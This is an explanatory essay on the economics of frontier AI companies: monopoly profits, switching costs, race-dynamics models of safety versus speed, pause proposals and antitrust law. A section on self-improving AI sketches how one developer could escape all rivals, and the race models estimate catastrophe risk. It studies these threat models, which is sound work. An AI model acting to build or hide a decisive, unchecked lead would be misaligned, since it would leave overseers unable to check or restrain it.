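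Amodei's example shows how a company can have high margins and still lose money. A model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but the company is meanwhile spending $10 billion to train its successor. Like a café in Chamberlin's model, the company charges well above marginal cost without earning an economic profit. Amodei thinks training budgets will eventually level off because they cannot keep growing faster than the economy. Patel objected that customers pay a premium only for a model that beats the alternatives, so a company can never stop improving its models. Amodei agreed that improvements would continue, but expected each new model to cost about as much as the last.

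The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib expect much lower profits. Their paper *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) defines a natural monopoly as a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. High training costs could create one, but Goldstein and Salib argue that companies just behind the frontier can follow cheaply. The research group Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every eight months. A model's performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a slightly weaker model can cost far less to train. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better one in late 2024 for just over $5 million, not counting the research that made it possible.

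Goldstein and Salib illustrate the result with a scenario for 2045. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year in a world economy of $672 trillion, but competition holds their profit margins to 1%. Each makes a profit of $100 billion, about as much as the most profitable technology companies make now. In Thiel's terms, they create enormous value (X) but capture a very small share of it (Y). The scenario shows that this combination is possible, but Goldstein and Salib chose the 1% margin as an illustration, not an estimate.

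Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Akash Kapur, a visiting fellow there, also expect competition to push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it. In *Up the Stack*, they argue that frontier models perform alike, cost their makers similar amounts and are easy for customers to swap. Estimates of investment in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s run from $4 trillion to $8 trillion. To recover that over five years at a net margin of 5%, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect AI companies to seek profits from products built on top of their models, which customers would find harder to leave.

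Amodei attributes cloud computing's profits to the cost of entry, while Narayanan and Kapur say cloud companies escaped thin margins by making it expensive for customers to leave, through fees for moving data out and discounts for committing to spend a certain amount. They also disagree about how much AI models differ from one another. Who is right about profits may depend on whether computing power stays scarce, since Kreps and Scheinkman's result requires limited capacity. Narayanan and Kapur expect the current shortage to end.

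Recent prices and profits don't settle the matter. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for its o3 model, but $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5, in August 2025. Competition may explain part of that fall, but running a model also became cheaper, so the price cut doesn't show whether OpenAI's margin shrank. Anthropic has had its first profitable quarter, but Narayanan and Kapur warn against judging the industry's future by a few quarters of rapid change.

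### How AI companies compare with Thiel's four sources

Frontier companies have proprietary technology, but their lead doesn't last long. Meta, DeepSeek and other developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to Goldstein and Salib, these developers consistently offer models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier. Customers may pay a great deal for the best model during those months, but its maker must then produce another advance. So far the AI industry resembles the disk drive industry more than it resembles search, where Google has had a long lead.

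Economies of scale offer a better case for monopoly. *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, accepts that competition among AI companies is fierce but finds forces that could concentrate the market later. A company with more customers can spread its training costs more widely. It can also use one general model for many kinds of work instead of paying for a separate model for each. Korinek and Vipra warn that the market could tip towards one company, and that companies controlling several stages of production, from computing power to finished products, could use that control against rivals.

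Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs matter only in relation to the size of the market. If a model costs $1 billion to train, that is $3.33 per user with 300 million users and $1.11 with 900 million. The larger company's advantage is only $2.22 per user, which a smaller rival could overcome with a product that some customers prefer. But the advantage grows if the next model costs $10 billion, as in Amodei's example. Running a model costs much more than copying ordinary software, so AI companies don't get the near-zero marginal cost that makes software profitable in Thiel's account.

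Network effects are weaker. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argues that a company with more users collects more data, which improves its product and attracts more users. This happened in Google search. But AI companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the methods that worked. Goldstein and Salib argue that this depends on good problems and reliable ways to check the answers, and very little on the number of users. Narayanan and Kapur say that OpenAI's store for customised chatbots also failed to become a marketplace that would retain customers. They add that business customers could still create a network effect if they let AI companies train on their private data, which few have been willing to do.

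Brand may protect AI companies more than Thiel would expect. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, even though many capable alternatives existed. Some users also become attached to a model's manner, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o after they protested its removal. Still, OpenAI's brand has not protected it from competition for business customers. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from about $1 billion in 2024 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. By March 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year, but Anthropic was narrowing the gap.

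Switching costs, which Narayanan and Kapur point to, are the most promising protection for AI companies, though Thiel does not list them. They include the time, money and knowledge a customer loses by changing supplier. An AI agent that has worked with every team in a company for years may hold more information about how the company operates than any document does. Unless the customer can move that information to another supplier, replacing the agent could be harder than replacing an employee. Google and Microsoft have an advantage because they can add AI to office software that businesses already use. An AI company could therefore earn lasting profits even if its model is no better than its rivals'. This would fit Thiel's description of where profit comes from, but it would fit poorly with his claim that such monopolies reward invention, because the company would owe its position to how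 hard it is for customers to leave.

### Could self-improving AI produce a last mover?

The strongest case for a single winner assumes that AI will take over the work of improving AI. A company slightly ahead would then have better AI systems doing its research, and those would build still better ones. If AI capability doubles every year, a company three months ahead of its rivals is about 19% more capable. If it doubles every month, that company is eight times as capable. Such a company might become Thiel's last mover even though every earlier leader had lost its lead.

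In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, one project would probably finish before any other had begun. He thought competitors would have time to catch up if this took years or decades, and that a transition lasting months could go either way. With open-weight models about six months behind, and other frontier companies presumably closer, one company would need to improve extremely fast to escape all its rivals. But the six-month lag is between released models. A company that kept its best model to itself could have a larger lead, and its rivals would have no product to study or imitate.

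Narayanan and Kapur consider a sudden escape of this kind highly implausible and expect the frontier to stay competitive. AI companies have adopted each major new research method at nearly the same time. Self-improvement could also weaken the leader's position. Amodei acknowledged to Patel that if AI models can build other AI models, that ability might spread through the economy and leave no company protected from competitors. The outcome would depend on whether rivals could get the improved models or learn how they were made, and whether they had enough computing power to use what they learned.

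## Whether fewer competitors would make AI safer

Thiel says that only a firm free of daily competition can care about more than money. By that reasoning, an AI company far ahead of its rivals could delay a release to make it safer, while a company one month ahead could not. Thiel did not draw this conclusion in the essay or the book, but researchers who study AI risk reached a similar one by modelling race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers to move faster and spend less on safety because the others might win.

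### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

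A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, and e is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which would be worth 0.3 to that team. Letting the leader win is worth the same (0.5 × 0.6), so the second team has no reason to overtake. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A large enough lead therefore makes the winner completely safe, as the extension of Thiel's argument predicts.

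The teams behave differently if none of them knows any capabilities, including its own. Each of n teams then wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at s = μ/(en). With μ at 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

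| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk, and more teams usually do too. More information about capabilities also raises it, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. But extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With the relative importance of capability (μ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

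Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. However, their model favours a single developer partly because it assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up enough speed, so a team with no rivals would never cause a disaster. A real monopolist might underestimate the danger or might not know how to make its AI safe at any speed.

### What later models add

Companies could also weaken the incentive to race without merging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model by having every company promise to donate part of any enormous profit, so that, in Thiel's terms, the winner keeps less of the value it creates. If companies value the donations as much as their own profits, promising to give away half the prize halves the effective enmity, and a given lead then supports twice the safety level.

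*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly human-level AI, even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Consolidation improves welfare in this model only in some circumstances.

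The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compared having fewer companies with a rule that binds all of them. In Gan's model, slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. With N companies, each accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard, a measure of accumulated catastrophic risk, by at least

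N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies and π equal to one half, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If a common rule slows every company equally, no company loses ground to a rival and the threshold falls to 0.25%.

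| | Computing power spent on capability | Months from automated AI engineering to AI that surpasses top experts | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Going from three companies to two helps, but a common rule helps far more. With one company, the formula also gives 0.25%, so a monopolist would choose the same slow pace as companies under the rule. Neither the monopolist nor those companies would count the harm a catastrophe does to everyone else.

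In Gan's model, companies would move at the same pace as a monopoly if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. Real open-source releases are delayed, leave some research private and help foreign rivals. The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting figure of 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

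Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion about information. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, and both are at risk whenever the more capable one gets ahead of safety knowledge. They race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses out of self-interest until safety knowledge catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pausing can last. Pausing is harder to sustain when companies hide their newest capabilities, because a company that breaks the pause can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

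In Fudenberg and Koh's account, transparency helps because the companies can react to each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level only once, so they use information mainly to judge whether a gamble is worth taking. Fudenberg and Koh's account of transparency is more realistic for frontier AI companies, which release new models every few months and can respond to their rivals.

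Competition can also encourage some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that build competing products on one supplier's language model. Competition generally led these companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, although the supplier could still invest too little. The paper's examples of harm include toxic output and misinformation. Customers can leave a company whose chatbot insults them, but they couldn't respond that way to a catastrophe that destroyed the market.

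There is less evidence from real behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 300 people played a simplified race in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward, but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. Players behaved almost identically whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had expected more caution at the higher risk.

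An exploratory analysis found that players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just done so. Evidence that players were more careful when ahead was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Every race had two players, so the experiment didn't test the effect of having fewer competitors.

### Fighting for a monopoly

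A company with a secure monopoly faces different incentives from companies competing to win one. In a type of contest that the economist Gordon Tullock analysed in 1980, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is worth 100, two equal rivals spend 25 each, and each expects a profit of 25. With five equal rivals, each spends 16 and expects a profit of only 4, and total spending rises from 50 to 80. If the prize doubles, so does the spending.

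Thiel would warn most founders to stay out of such a contest, but he also tells them that the greatest rewards go to the last mover. If several AI companies each believe they can be that company, the promise of a lasting monopoly gives them a reason to race. The effect can be large in Gan's model, where making a head start half as decisive lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, with the number of companies held at three.

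A careful company might still win the race, but it would then have great power. Customers and governments would have no comparable supplier, and outsiders without a similar system would find it harder to check the company's safety claims.

Thiel has expressed a version of this fear. At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June 2026, he called Anthropic "a woke liberal company" that was "winning the AI race", and suggested that it could use its lead to influence the 2028 American elections. According to developia's *peter thiel called the pope a communist*, he offered no evidence. Thiel also thought Anthropic could "completely outwit" any attempt by Elon Musk to counter it through his social network, X, according to Kew's (2026) *Billionaire Tech Mogul Peter Thiel Warns Woke AI Company Anthropic Could Rig 2028 Election*, an article for the right-wing website Gateway Pundit.

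Thiel also opposes AI regulation. In lectures in Nashville that autumn, he described it as a step towards a "one world government", which he associates with the Antichrist (Tuddenham, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*). He also argued at Aspen, according to the National Catholic Reporter, that Pope Leo XIV's call for regulation would slow down only the American side of the race with China.

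These views are consistent if Thiel accepts private monopolies because new companies can displace them, and rejects world government because nothing could displace it. But a company that could swing elections and outwit its most powerful critics would also be hard to displace. If Thiel believes what he said about Anthropic, then winning a monopoly through invention doesn't make a company trustworthy, and its conduct depends on who runs it and who can restrain it. Because he rejects regulation, he has to rely heavily on competitors to restrain it, even though he advises founders to escape competition.

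### Competitive pressure on AI companies

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that its safety work made its position harder. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes his view that a company on the sidelines would "lose and stop existing". Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion, so it was not short of money like Thiel's struggling restaurant owner. But Amodei said the company was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold each year. A rich company can still feel unable to slow down if its investors expect such growth.

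Amodei's account is direct evidence of pressure, but he has an interest in stressing how much Anthropic gives up for safety, and he did not name a precaution that it had dropped. Company safety rules provide more specific evidence. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes a leading AI company that expects to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably do the same.

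An AI company can pause on its own even when it has competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused model training after a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman then said that developers might have to pace AI progress to give society time to adapt. But OpenAI paused after an actual breach, and a company may find it harder to pause over a danger that has not yet appeared.

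### Attempts to limit the race

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggested this might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the race model, the promise would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. But it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was close enough and shared the right values, and a company with billions of dollars at stake has strong reasons to decide that the rival doesn't qualify.

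More recent proposals would slow every company but leave them all in business. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the idea. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to only 54%, because companies respond by racing faster.

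On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores.

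Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's abilities without improving its text prediction. If companies can't agree on a measure, they can't check whether a rival is keeping to the limit. If they adopt a poor one, they would just compete on the abilities it leaves out.

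### Doctorow's objection and antitrust law

The writer Cory Doctorow (2026) argues in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* that AI companies want protection from one another. Because customers can easily switch chatbots, each company must keep paying for better models. A pact to stop competing would end this expense, but it would be illegal and would leave the market open to Chinese open-weight models. Doctorow suspects that warnings about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could persuade governments to permit such a pact. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly argues that the regulation Amodei wants would entrench Anthropic.

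Anthropic replies that it supports rules that burden the leaders more than smaller competitors. For example, it backed a California law, SB 53, that exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. It also says its preferred form of pacing would slow only the most capable models, so other companies could catch up. This would weaken the leaders' advantage and probably lower prices. But the leaders would also save some of the billions they spend training each new model, so pacing could still raise their profits.

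Doctorow gives good reason to examine the companies' motives, but a company can want less competition and still be right about the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies slow down only because it serves their interests. An agreement's terms are a better test than its supporters' motives. An agreement that limits only dangerous capabilities would protect the companies much less than one that also restricts prices and market entry.

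American antitrust law allows a company to slow down on its own, and to lobby for a law that slows everyone. Agreements between competitors are riskier. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the FTC confirm that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that without such assurances, fear of an investigation may discourage companies from working together.

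A joint pause is harder to defend than joint research, because the companies would be agreeing to hold back better products. Safety may not justify such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful and said that exceptions were up to Congress. Congress could limit AI development by law, so that companies would not need to agree on limits privately, but the law would not bind developers in China.
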